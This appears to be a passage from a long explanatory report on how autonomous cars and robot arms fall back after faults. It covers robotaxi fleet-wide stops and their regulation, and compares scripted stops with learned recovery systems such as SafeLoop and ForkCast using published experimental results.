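Waiting for help is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the ambulance crew was stuck in either case. The cars fell short of the expected result under Smith's test, because working cars on ordinary city streets could often have waited at the kerb.

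### Why a whole fleet stops at once

The cars in a fleet use the same software, maps, data network and remote staff, so a problem with any of these can stop hundreds of cars at once. Testing a single car may not reveal such a problem. If cars failed independently, stops would have little effect on a city's traffic. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each out of action 0.1% of the time, one car would be stopped on average, and the chance of more than five being stopped at the same moment would be below 1 in 1,000.

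In a hypothetical fleet, ten remote operators look after 1,000 cars. Each operator takes one minute per request, so together they can clear 600 requests an hour. On a normal day each car drives for five hours before it needs help, so the fleet makes about 200 requests an hour and almost every car keeps moving.

Then the power fails, and each car needs help after 10 minutes of driving. The operators still clear 10 requests a minute, and each answer gives one car another 10 minutes on the road. The number of cars moving at any time is therefore about

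$$10 \text{ answers per minute} \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 100.$$

The other 900 stand still. Since the operators need 100 minutes to get through all 1,000 cars, each car drives for 10 minutes, spends one with an operator and waits for 89.

The change is abrupt. If requests arrive evenly, no queue forms as long as cars can drive for at least 99 minutes between requests:

| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Wait for an operator |
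|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 997 | None |
| 99 minutes | 990 | None |
| 50 minutes | 500 | 49 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 89 minutes |

A company could therefore run this fleet for months, watch requests triple, and see no sign of trouble. The company would need about 91 operators instead of 10 to keep the cars moving during the power cut.

After Senator Edward Markey questioned self-driving companies in February 2026, Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. If each answer took a minute, a queue would begin to form once the average car needed help more often than about every 43 minutes.

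Cars could probably ask for help more often than this before a queue formed. Waymo says the average response time is a matter of seconds, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. If each answer took an assistant 10 seconds, each car could ask about every 7 minutes without causing a queue. But assistants are allowed to answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, so not all 70 are available for every car. Nobody outside the company can do the calculation properly without knowing how often the cars asked for help during the power cut. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

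Besides hiring more operators, a company can run fewer cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it will reduce the number of cars available for rides if its remote staff are overstretched. In the invented example, 10 operators can support 110 cars during the power cut, with 100 moving and 10 receiving help. As many cars would be moving as before, without 890 others waiting in the road. But the company would first have to get the surplus cars off the streets, and many of them might need an operator's help once more to leave.

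A more thorough solution is for the vehicle to reach safety without an answer from a remote worker. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the driverless-truck company Aurora has such a requirement. If no remote worker responds, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, so the queue for remote help no longer determines where it stops. But the truck's own driving system has to complete the manoeuvre, so this works when the system cannot work out how to proceed, but not when it is badly damaged.

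### Wuhan: a hundred cars and no clear cause

Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, halted in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. The only official cause is "system failure", reported in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). On 1 April the police were still investigating what had failed.

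Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought that a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. This is an outsider's inference from so many cars stopping together, but it fits one passenger's experience. The passenger's car halted on an elevated ring road, and about half an hour later a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause.

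The same passenger, whose 20-minute journey took almost two hours, said that his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency call system responded. If so, the car could still drive and had somewhere better to stop, so its halt in the lane fell short of the expected minimal risk condition. His account can't establish this for the other cars. Police reported no injuries, but videos online showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind, which is a risk of stopping in a live lane.

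A car that loses its connection doesn't have to stop where it is. Waymo and Zoox both told Senator Markey that their cars can pull over without a connection. Neither company gave test results, but cutting the data link to many cars at once would be a simple way to check their claims.

### Austin: one car in the wrong place

In March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas, that left three people dead and 14 in hospital. It blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way. A single stationary car was enough to obstruct the emergency response because of when and where it stopped.

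Tandon and colleagues attribute the obstruction to the car's fallback behaviour but classify it as a failure of perception and planning. The distinction affects the remedy, because a car that correctly decided to stop needs a better place to do it, while one that failed to recognise an ambulance needs better perception and might have blocked the road even without a fallback. Tandon and colleagues don't say how long the delay lasted or whether it harmed a patient.

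Their wider collection of incidents has a similar weakness. It includes a car that drove through an emergency scene into fallen power lines and another that drove away from police officers, and both cars should have stopped. Other incidents support the argument better. In 2023, about 10 robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and couldn't clear the road. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as intended, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

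A list of incidents is enough to refute the claim that a stopped car is always safe. It can't show how often stops do harm, because nobody reports the stops that cause no trouble. Whether cars should stop less often depends on what they would have done instead.

### Getting a stopped car moving again

Engineers and regulators have written far more about reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC) than about leaving one. Kröger and Brettin found that the existing rules largely end once the car has stopped. ISO's standard prohibits an automatic restart, and the European Union allows a fully automated vehicle to leave an MRC only after the system's own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the MRC is gone.

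Under German rules, the car proposes manoeuvres to a remote operator, who checks and accepts one. The car can also ask the operator to suggest an alternative. Under Swiss rules, only a driver at the scene may move a car that the driving system can't move by itself. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for removing a car whose fault remains, or for handling a partial fault, such as the loss of a backup power supply.

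The European condition makes sense for a car on the shoulder, but applying it strictly to a car in a motorway lane could do harm. A car with a lasting sensor fault would have to stay in the lane, even if creeping 30 metres to the shoulder would be much safer.

Moving the car has its own risks, however, and the remote operator has to weigh them. Kröger and Brettin go through the choices by stopping place:

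- **In a motorway lane**, there is a strong reason to move. But the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to set off.
- **On a motorway shoulder**, the risk is usually lowest. Even if the car works again, rejoining fast traffic may be more dangerous than waiting for a recovery vehicle.
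- **On an urban or rural road**, the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped cars, so the operator usually has more time.

The operator must decide using information mainly from the stopped car, whose sensors may have caused the stop. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes when they must act quickly after hours with little to do, perhaps for several cars at once. They see a paradox in relying on human judgement to rescue a machine built to remove human error.

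They listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and worked through five of them in brainstorming sessions with up to eight people. In most of the resulting scenarios the car reached an MRC, but in some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or outside its design limits. These are expert judgements about imagined cases, so they are useful for finding gaps but not for estimating how common each outcome is. The analysis covers private cars. For fleets, Kröger and Brettin add that the shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles.

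Some companies have tools for moving a stranded car. Waymo's tool lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move from a lane of a fast road onto the adjacent shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets remote staff take direct control of a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Both tools need a working data link, so neither would help if the link had failed.

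### What regulators have asked for

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into emergency scenes. The regulator called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and said that such scenes are not rare edge cases.

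If emergency scenes are an ordinary part of city driving, a car that stops in the way at one has failed at its normal task, even if it carried out the stop correctly. In its letter, NHTSA demanded solutions and announced meetings by the end of the month, but it set no test for a car to pass. The agency added in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun work on performance standards and on its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017.

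The rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can declare an emergency area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Companies must also report when a vehicle becomes immobilised. The department can limit the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

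From 1 July 2026, police can also issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains.

These measures deal with several of the problems in San Francisco. With a 30-second limit, calls from a fire crew can't wait in the same queue as 900 cars. The emergency areas will help less in the first minutes after a shooting, because cars can't respond until an official sends the message. Emergency areas also can't move a car that has lost its connection.

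California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires an applicant to describe how the car will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, which includes moving a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable". An applicant for a driverless service must also describe how it will deal with cars that have reached an MRC and who will be responsible. These requirements fill part of the gap that Kröger and Brettin identified, although they don't set a level of performance.

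The phrase "to the extent practicable" leaves Smith's question open. After the collision with the deer, reaching the shoulder is practicable only for a car with spare sensors. If regulators judge each car by its own equipment, they hold a poorly equipped car to a lower standard.

California's definition of an MRC has also changed. The version the DMV proposed in January, in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), replaces "low-risk operating condition" with J3016's "stable, stopped condition". This makes the rules easier to compare with other countries' and drops the requirement that the remaining risk be low.

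Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* uses nearly the same words, defining an MRC as a "stable and stopped condition". A car stopped across a junction could meet this definition. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed a state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. Under TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, each applicant acknowledges in writing that its vehicles can achieve an MRC if the driving system fails, and certifies that it has given the state police a plan for emergency workers.

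The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles may act against an authorised company only if its cars operate in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Serious bodily injury includes a substantial risk of death, so a car that blocks an ambulance might qualify, but a hundred cars that block traffic for two hours without endangering anyone probably would not. The company also gets time to correct the problem before the department can suspend or restrict its authorisation.

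### When nobody knows what is wrong

Defenders of the simple stop reply that a damaged car often can't identify what has failed. Every further manoeuvre depends on parts that may be faulty, while standing still depends on very few parts. On the invented scale from earlier, stopping in the lane scored 3 and crawling to the shoulder scored 5, which could represent a 5% chance of a crash that scores 100. Crawling is better only if that chance is below 3%, and a car that can't identify its own fault has little basis for estimating it.

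The Cruise crash supports this reply, because the car misjudged what had happened and the extra manoeuvre caused the harm. The San Francisco case does not, because the cars were working and the cause was external, so they could have waited at the kerb with little added risk. Uncertainty about a fault justifies the first stop, after which someone has to find out what is wrong, but it does not justify leaving a car in the road for an hour.

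A blind stop also has risks. Brettin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions. In their view, a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it happens to end well.

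Crash records can't show that a robotaxi's stops are harmless. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Operators can also argue that this large benefit of caution outweighs some blocked roads. But the figure counts only crashes involving Waymo's cars. If a patient died because a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the figure would not include that death.

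### Somewhere to stop

If the danger comes from where cars stop, road authorities could build safer stopping places. Some motorways without a continuous hard shoulder already have lay-bys for broken-down vehicles. Cities could reserve bays near junctions, and fleet operators could rent space off the street. A car would store these places in its map and keep a route to the nearest one ready while its systems still worked.

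Whether a car can reach a lay-by instead of stopping in the road depends on the fault. If lay-bys are 1.5 kilometres apart, a car that has just passed one must drive almost that far to the next. At 10 metres per second this takes about two and a half minutes, during which the car needs steering, power and some way to follow its lane. A car whose connection has failed can do this easily, but one that has lost its main computer probably can't and will stop in the road.

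Finding enough kerb space is a harder problem. If each parked car needs 6 metres of kerb, the 1,500 that stalled in San Francisco would have needed 9 kilometres, in a city where parked cars already fill most kerbs. Bays sized for a few independent breakdowns would fill within minutes when a whole fleet stops. Reserved bays also take space from other people, which raises the question of who should pay for them.

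### Driving only where the stop works

Kröger and Brettin propose limiting where the cars may drive. If a minimal risk manoeuvre on a stretch of road would leave the car in an unacceptable position that the operator cannot resolve, the car shouldn't drive that stretch automatically, even if it drives well there. The operational design domain (ODD) would then depend on the fallback as well as the learned controller.

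Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to cars that rely on remote help. In their example, an automated car reaches roadworks that its software can't handle, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the car is left in conditions its own system wasn't designed for. Nobody can realistically guarantee a perfect mobile network, so they propose a separate onboard system that only performs the minimal risk manoeuvre. They would allow remote driving only where that system can bring the car to an adequate stop. The safety argument then depends on the manoeuvre, which engineers can test, rather than on the network.

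This is the most complete of the replies, but it could rule out tunnels, bridges and elevated roads without a shoulder, such as the one where the passenger in Wuhan was stuck, unless the car can reliably reach an exit. Many useful trips need at least one such road.

A map of permitted roads isn't enough either, because the same stop can be acceptable at one time but not at another. It may be acceptable for one robotaxi to stand on a side street for 5 minutes, but not for 20 to stand there for 89 minutes. An operator that wants to rely on this reply would have to limit how many of its cars are in an area at once, based on how many could stop there together and how quickly its staff could clear them.

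## The case for learning the recovery as well

Stopping is less disruptive for a robot arm than for a car, because nobody has to drive around the arm, but it still leaves the original problem in place. If a ring has caught on the tip of a peg, it will block every new attempt, even if the arm returns to its home position first. An engineer could write one script to push the ring down, another to stand a fallen cup upright, and another to move a pencil off the rim of a box. Roboticists who favour learned recovery doubt that such a list can ever be long enough, so they want to train the recovery policy as well.

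### Learning the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second controller to reset the robot between practice attempts. The forward controller attempts the task, and the reset controller receives reward for returning the robot to states like those it started from. For a simulated walking robot, that means standing upright again.

The reset controller also provides the monitor. During training it learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the reset begins afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is roughly the probability that the reset will work. The forward controller may take its next action only if

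$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If the robot is estimated to be unable to recover from a proposed action, the reset controller takes over before the robot acts. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. Simplex also checks one step ahead, but it uses a proof instead of an estimate. Actions that pass the check keep the robot inside a learned version of the recoverable set, which grows as the reset controller improves.

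Early in training the estimate is poor, so the robot can still end up somewhere it can't return from. If several resets in a row fail, a person has to step in. The estimate is also unreliable in states that the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several copies of $Q_{\text{reset}}$ from different random starting points. In the most cautious version, the robot aborts if any copy's estimate falls below the threshold.

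In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 removed 78% of the manual resets without lengthening the training. In a simulated pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many. The falls did no damage in simulation, but a real robot would have had to survive the ones that remained.

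Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues gave the second controller a different aim in *Recovery RL* (2021). It doesn't have to return to the start, only to get away from danger. Engineers first collect examples of the harm they want to avoid, and the software learns from them to estimate the risk of an action,

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k c_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big],$$

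where $c$ is 1 at the step when harm occurs, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant harm count for less. If the proposed action is too risky, a recovery policy trained to reduce $Q_{\text{risk}}$ acts instead. The task controller can then pursue its reward without also having to learn caution, but somebody has to supply the examples of harm.

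### SafeLoop: a learned warning and a planned retreat

SafeLoop, which Lou and colleagues published in September 2026, applies a similar idea to vision-language-action models (VLAs). It leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a predictor, a memory of safe poses and a small network that decides what to do.

The predictor receives three camera frames, the arm's joint readings and the VLA's proposed action. It estimates the risk of two kinds of hazard. Body hazards are collisions, a stuck arm and uncontrolled motion. Object hazards are drops, topples and disturbing things that have nothing to do with the task. A missed grasp is a failure but not a hazard, because it damages nothing. For each kind, the predictor outputs the probability of a hazard within the next $\tau$ steps and an estimate of the time left,

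$$\Delta_t = \frac{\min(t_* - t,\ \tau)}{\tau},$$

where $t_*$ is the time of the next hazard. A value near 0 means that the hazard is imminent, and 1 means that none is due within $\tau$ steps.

About once a second, the deciding network takes in these four numbers and the arm's recent positions, then selects whether to continue, record the current pose as a safe waypoint, or roll back. Lou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding finished tasks and penalising hazards and needless interventions.

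Nothing about the retreat is learned. The software selects the recorded pose with the lowest predicted risk, and a motion planner computes a path to it and checks the path for collisions. A "safe" waypoint is only a pose that the predictor rated as low-risk, and it hasn't been proven safe. If no suitable pose or path exists, the arm doesn't retreat. After a retreat, the VLA resumes, and because its output is partly random, it may act differently. If it repeats the mistake, a limit on rollbacks keeps the arm from retreating and retrying forever.

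The main test of SafeLoop used 24 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard collection of household tasks for robot arms, with 16 random seeds each, or 384 runs per method. Adding SafeLoop to OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, cut the share of runs with a body hazard from 22.9% to 5.7%, while the success rate hardly changed (67.7% before, 68.2% after). On real arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, hazards fell by about 78% on average over 25 runs per task, and success stayed at its previous level.

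Results for another VLA, $\pi_0$, allow a comparison with simpler fallbacks. Two of these fallbacks use SAFE, an earlier method that detects failures from the VLA's internal features.

| Fallback | Success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| Stop when SAFE raises an alarm | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| Backtrack when SAFE raises an alarm | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
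| Stay in place and sample a new action | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Roll back, with fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Plain stopping prevented body hazards about as well as SafeLoop did, with a difference of half a percentage point, or two runs. It lowered the success rate by about three percentage points. It also prevented fewer object hazards, but SAFE's alarm for these often comes only after the object has fallen, so a better alarm might have helped plain stopping too. Backtracking is hard to compare fairly because it used up steps and sometimes ran out of time, while SafeLoop's retreats don't count against the VLA's step limit.

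When Lou and colleagues attached a plain stop to SafeLoop's predictor, success fell to nearly zero. The VLA alone succeeded in 59.4% of runs, so the predictor must have raised an alarm in almost all of those successful runs. Yet at least 49% of the unprotected runs contained no hazard, which suggests that many of the alarms were false. A false alarm does little harm if the robot makes a short retreat and continues, whereas a stop ends the task. Rolling back therefore lets engineers use a much more sensitive monitor, which is the best argument for it in the results.

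Sampling a new action without moving the arm prevented few body hazards, because it doesn't free an arm wedged against a cupboard. A motion planner helps by pulling the arm out. Replacing the learned decision with fixed thresholds made a difference of only about two percentage points for each kind of hazard. SafeLoop is therefore good evidence for pairing a learned predictor with a planned retreat, but it can't support learned recovery motions because it doesn't use any.

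### What the other systems learn

Five other systems from 2025 and 2026 divide recovery differently between learning and scripting. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that checks on the VLA every 10 steps and outputs a corrective movement. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a complete second controller for repairs. *RESETTLE* nudges the arm towards a pose from a successful demonstration. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written repairs and trains only the choice between them. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the original VLA a new picture to aim for.

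| System | When to intervene | Which repair | Who or what moves the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLoop | Learned | Fixed rule | Motion planner |
| FailSafe | Learned | Learned | Learned correction |
| Recova, on real arms | General-purpose vision-language model | The same model | Learned recovery policy, then a scripted return home |
| *RESETTLE* | Fixed threshold | Learned search for a similar demonstration | Formula with a small learned correction |
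| ForkCast | Learned | Learned | Scripted camera move or planned re-grasp |
| Back to the Familiar Future | Detector that uses joint and gripper readings | Learned | The original VLA |

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a single script fits too few situations. At each decision, their software can let the VLA continue, move the camera to a better view and query the VLA again, or plan a new grasp at the object's current position. A learned model predicts what the camera would show 64 control steps after each option, and a second network scores how far the task has progressed in that prediction. The software carries out the option with the highest score. In simulation, they either hid the target behind a thin pillar or shifted it by 4 centimetres early in the run, with 30 episodes per condition.

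| | Undisturbed | Object shifted | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Fixed camera strategy | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Fixed re-grasp strategy | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Learned choice | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |

Each script helped with the disturbance it suited and either did nothing for the other or made it worse. The learned choice was best or tied for best in every case. Over both disturbances, it succeeded in 18 of 60 episodes and the better script in 13, a difference that could be due to chance. A privileged version, which tried every option from the same simulator state and kept the one with the most progress, succeeded in only 19. Choosing better among the same options would therefore have added almost nothing, and further progress would have to come from better repairs or a better VLA. This supports the complaint about short lists of scripts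 more than the learned choice's results do.

The results for RESETTLE point the other way. When two independently sampled proposals for the next actions keep disagreeing, its software looks up the most similar moment in a successful demonstration of the same task. It then computes one movement

$$a = \text{clip}(a_{\text{servo}} + r),$$

where $a_{\text{servo}}$ points from the arm's present state to the demonstrated one, $r$ is a learned correction based on the camera images, and clipping keeps the command within the robot's limits. A guard drops $r$ if it points too far away from $a_{\text{servo}}$ and limits its size. After that one movement, the VLA resumes.

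A recovery that combined a formula with a learned correction raised three controllers' success rates by 8.7, 3.7 and 4.4 percentage points on about 10,000 simulated cases. Without the learned correction, the gains were still 6.6, 2.9 and 2.9 points, so the formula provided 66% to 78% of the benefit, although it needed a learned image encoder to find a demonstration.

### Where the failures come from

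Recordings of real failures are scarce, and breaking things on purpose to make more is expensive. Advocates of learned recovery argue that a simulator can supply the failures needed for training.

Lin and colleagues begin with a motion planner that completes a task in stages. Their software shifts or rotates the arm's target pose in one stage, or freezes the arm, so that the task fails. It then proposes a movement from the wrong pose back to the correct path and replays the task with this movement inserted. The software keeps only the corrections that make the task succeed as training data. The method produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections from three tasks with cubes.

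With the resulting model, a weak VLA's success rate on those tasks rose from 14.7% to 37.3%, and a strong one's rose from 90.7% to 98.7%, a gain of 6 runs out of 75. The model also helped with a sphere and a charger that weren't in its training data. But it corrects only motion errors, where the arm is stuck or in the wrong place, so it wouldn't help with a cup that has already fallen over.

Liu and colleagues also address disturbed scenes. An AI coding agent builds a simulated copy of the robot's workstation from camera recordings, attempts the task there, and works out repairs for any failures. Successful repairs become training data for a recovery policy that follows instructions such as "push the stuck ring down". On the real robot, a vision-language model detects problems, specifies the repair, and compares the scene with images from the start to check whether the repair worked. The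 arm then returns to its home position and tries the task again. If no repair works, a person demonstrates one, which becomes training data for the next round.

On four real-world tasks with 20 trials each, the original controller succeeded in 19 of 80 trials. Retraining it on its own successes and human demonstrations raised this to 62, and adding the recovery policy raised it to 70. Most of the improvement came from a better task controller. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version that returned the robot to its home position and retried, so it is unclear how many of the 8 additional successes needed a learned recovery.

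They also report that, on one task, people had to take over in 7 of 8 episodes in the first round of training and in none of 7 in the fourth. That is encouraging, but even if people were needed in a third of episodes, seven in a row would pass without them about 6% of the time. In a later session with four robots, people controlled the arms for 11% of the time.

More failure data may not be enough. *LIBERO-RECOVER* collected 2,178 situations in which robot controllers had gone wrong in simulation, and tested how often controllers could still finish the task from there. Four people also recorded 3,184 demonstrations of recoveries. Adding these to the training data of one VLA, GR00T N1.5, raised its success after failures from 17.8% to 21.2%. Its success on ordinary tasks, where it has to notice and correct its own mistakes, rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, success on ordinary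 tasks fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%. The controllers had learned something about acting from a failed state, but apparently not how to recognise that they were in one.

Training the VLA itself on recoveries can make it less reliable. Shin and colleagues tried three ways of doing so with a small set of recovery attempts. Success after deliberately caused failures fell from 52.5% to between 25.0% and 48.3%, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 93.2% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. They recommend leaving the VLA unchanged and training a separate component to guide it. Liu and colleagues likewise keep the task controller and the recovery policy separate, each with its own data.

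### Failing in the same places

A learned recovery policy takes over exactly when the situation has become unusual, and an unusual situation may be outside its training data too. The chance that both controllers fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{task controller fails}) \times P(\text{recovery fails} \mid \text{task controller fails}).$$

The recovery policy's performance matters only in the states where the other controller has already failed, so its average performance is irrelevant.

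GR00T failed in 13.5% of ordinary tasks, but in 82.2% of cases when it started from a failure in LIBERO-RECOVER. If a second attempt by GR00T had an independent 13.5% chance of failing, 1.8% of tasks would remain unfinished. With an 82.2% chance of failing, 11.1% would remain unfinished. This is only a rough illustration, because the failures in LIBERO-RECOVER came from several controllers. GR00T is also a VLA without recovery training, so its result is a baseline that a dedicated recovery policy has to beat.

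The kind of failure matters a great deal. LIBERO-RECOVER grades failures by what it takes to undo them:

- **Level 1:** repeat the same action, for example after a missed grasp.
- **Level 2:** adapt the action, because the object has moved a little.
- **Level 3:** restore the object first, such as a bowl that has been knocked out of place.
- **Level 4:** clear away something else that now blocks the task.

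Across six controllers and four groups of tasks, the best result was 56.9% at level 1 and 12.4% at level 4. In the group with the longest tasks, no controller recovered from any level 4 failure. Harder failures were rarer, so a script that backs off and retries may be enough for a large share of mistakes. Scripts are not enough at levels 3 and 4, where the repair depends on what has moved, and the controllers are also weakest at those levels.

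Advocates of learned recovery have several replies. SafeLoop acts before the hazard and returns the arm to a pose it has just passed through, so the VLA resumes from a fairly familiar position. Shin and colleagues instead give the VLA a familiar goal. Their method requires a VLA that predicts future images as it works. Before the robot moves, the VLA generates a series of images showing how the task should progress. After a failure, a trained selector picks one of these images, and the VLA works towards it from the robot's current state.

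In 480 simulated episodes with one deliberate failure each, this raised success from 56.3% to 74.0% if the software was told when the failure had happened. When it had to detect the failure itself, success was 64.4%, so more than half of the gain depended on perfect timing. Using pictures of states the robot had actually passed through, again with perfect timing, gave 62.3%.

A simpler measure is to shorten the action chunks so that the controller receives new observations more often. In LIBERO-RECOVER, recovery became less successful as the chunks grew from 4 commands to 32. None of these measures completely removes the shared weakness, because a predictor, a selector and a recovery policy all have to interpret the same unfamiliar scene, often through the same cameras.

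### Finished tasks and broken glasses

Most of these experiments measure whether the robot finishes its task. A robot that drops a cup, picks it up and puts it on the shelf counts as a success, even if the cup is now cracked. Shin and colleagues excluded irreversible failures from their tests, including physical damage and objects that leave the workspace. RESETTLE moves the arm towards a demonstrated pose but doesn't guarantee that it avoids obstacles on the way, and a scripted straight-line return home has much the same limitation.

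A robot that succeeds more often can also do more damage. In the SafeLoop comparison, sampling new actions on the spot gave the highest success rate, 60.4%, but led to three times as many runs with body hazards as SafeLoop. SafeLoop removed three quarters of the body hazards without changing the success rate.

Some advocates of learned recovery measure something closer to harm. Lou and colleagues count hazards, and Eysenbach and colleagues count the times the robot couldn't get back by itself. Liu and colleagues count human takeovers, which is useful for planning staff but doesn't distinguish a jammed pencil from a smashed screen. A developer who wants to use any of these systems as a safety measure would need counts of the specific harms it is meant to prevent, with and without the learned part.

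### Who checks the recovery policy

An engineer can calculate how far an arm travels before its brakes stop it, but can't make a similar calculation for a learned recovery policy. A developer who replaces a scripted reset with one therefore has two learned controllers to validate. The recovery policy may also change, so evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. In Recova, both controllers stay fixed while the robots collect data and change when the round ends.

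The usual answer is to limit what the learned part can do. In SafeLoop and ForkCast, it can only let the VLA continue or choose a motion that a planner or script then produces. A bad choice may waste time or come too late, but engineers can examine each planned retreat or re-grasp separately. RESETTLE's guard limits the size of the learned correction. These limits also restrict what the recovery can achieve, and ForkCast's privileged version shows how quickly a short list of options stops being enough.

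A checked stop can back up a recovery policy that produces its own motions. The design by Mehmood and colleagues already allows this, since its monitor checks every proposed recovery. On an arm, a filter such as PACS could check the learned recovery policy just as it checks the ordinary controller. The learned policy would then be responsible for resuming the task and the stop for preventing collisions.

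Constraining learned recovery with a safety check is probably the most defensible way to use it today, because a poor repair would mostly waste time. But this protects only against harms that the check covers. A filter that keeps the arm away from people won't prevent the recovery policy from spilling hot coffee by tipping a tilted cup the wrong way. Liu and colleagues check each repair with a vision-language model, but that model is itself learned and runs only after the repair is over.

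### Learned recovery on the road

None of these experiments involved a car, and there is much less evidence for learned recovery in driving. Researchers have verified one emergency braking controller that learned by trial and error, but braking for an obstacle is a much narrower task than choosing where to stop after a fault. NVIDIA's design and the others described earlier use written rules or conventional planning for that choice, even where learned perception supplies the inputs.

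The methods for robot arms don't transfer easily to driving. A car on a motorway can't return to a waypoint it passed ten seconds ago or retry a lane change that ended in a collision. A simulator can produce millions of sensor faults, but the outcome of a recovery also depends on how other drivers react when the car slows down or swerves, and those reactions are hard to simulate well.

In the Cruise crash, a script pulled the car over when it should have stayed still. A recovery policy trained on a wider range of crashes might have kept it stopped, but the training data would have had to include people trapped under the car, and the car's sensors would have had to distinguish that case from an ordinary side collision.

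A more modest option is to copy ForkCast and let a learned model choose between stopping in the lane, moving to the shoulder and driving on to an exit, while conventional software carries out the manoeuvre. Engineers could still analyse each manoeuvre separately. The model would have to choose much faster than ForkCast, though, which takes about 1.4 seconds to compare three options, not counting the time to generate them. A car at 25 metres per second travels about 35 metres in that time.

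## Does the monitor hand over in time?

A recovery policy, whether a proven braking routine or a learned repair, does nothing until a monitor triggers it. If the monitor hands over too late or not at all, the system may leave the set of states from which the policy can recover. If it hands over when the learned controller would have coped, it interrupts useful work, and on a road it may leave a working car stopped in traffic. Making a monitor more sensitive usually means fewer late or missed handovers but more unnecessary ones.

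### Measuring a hazard or estimating a failure

Some monitors compare a physical quantity, such as distance, force or speed, with a limit. Engineers can calculate this limit from the physics of the machine, as with the 25.6 metres that a braking car needed. The monitor fails if the sensor or the model of the machine is wrong, and engineers can test for both errors.

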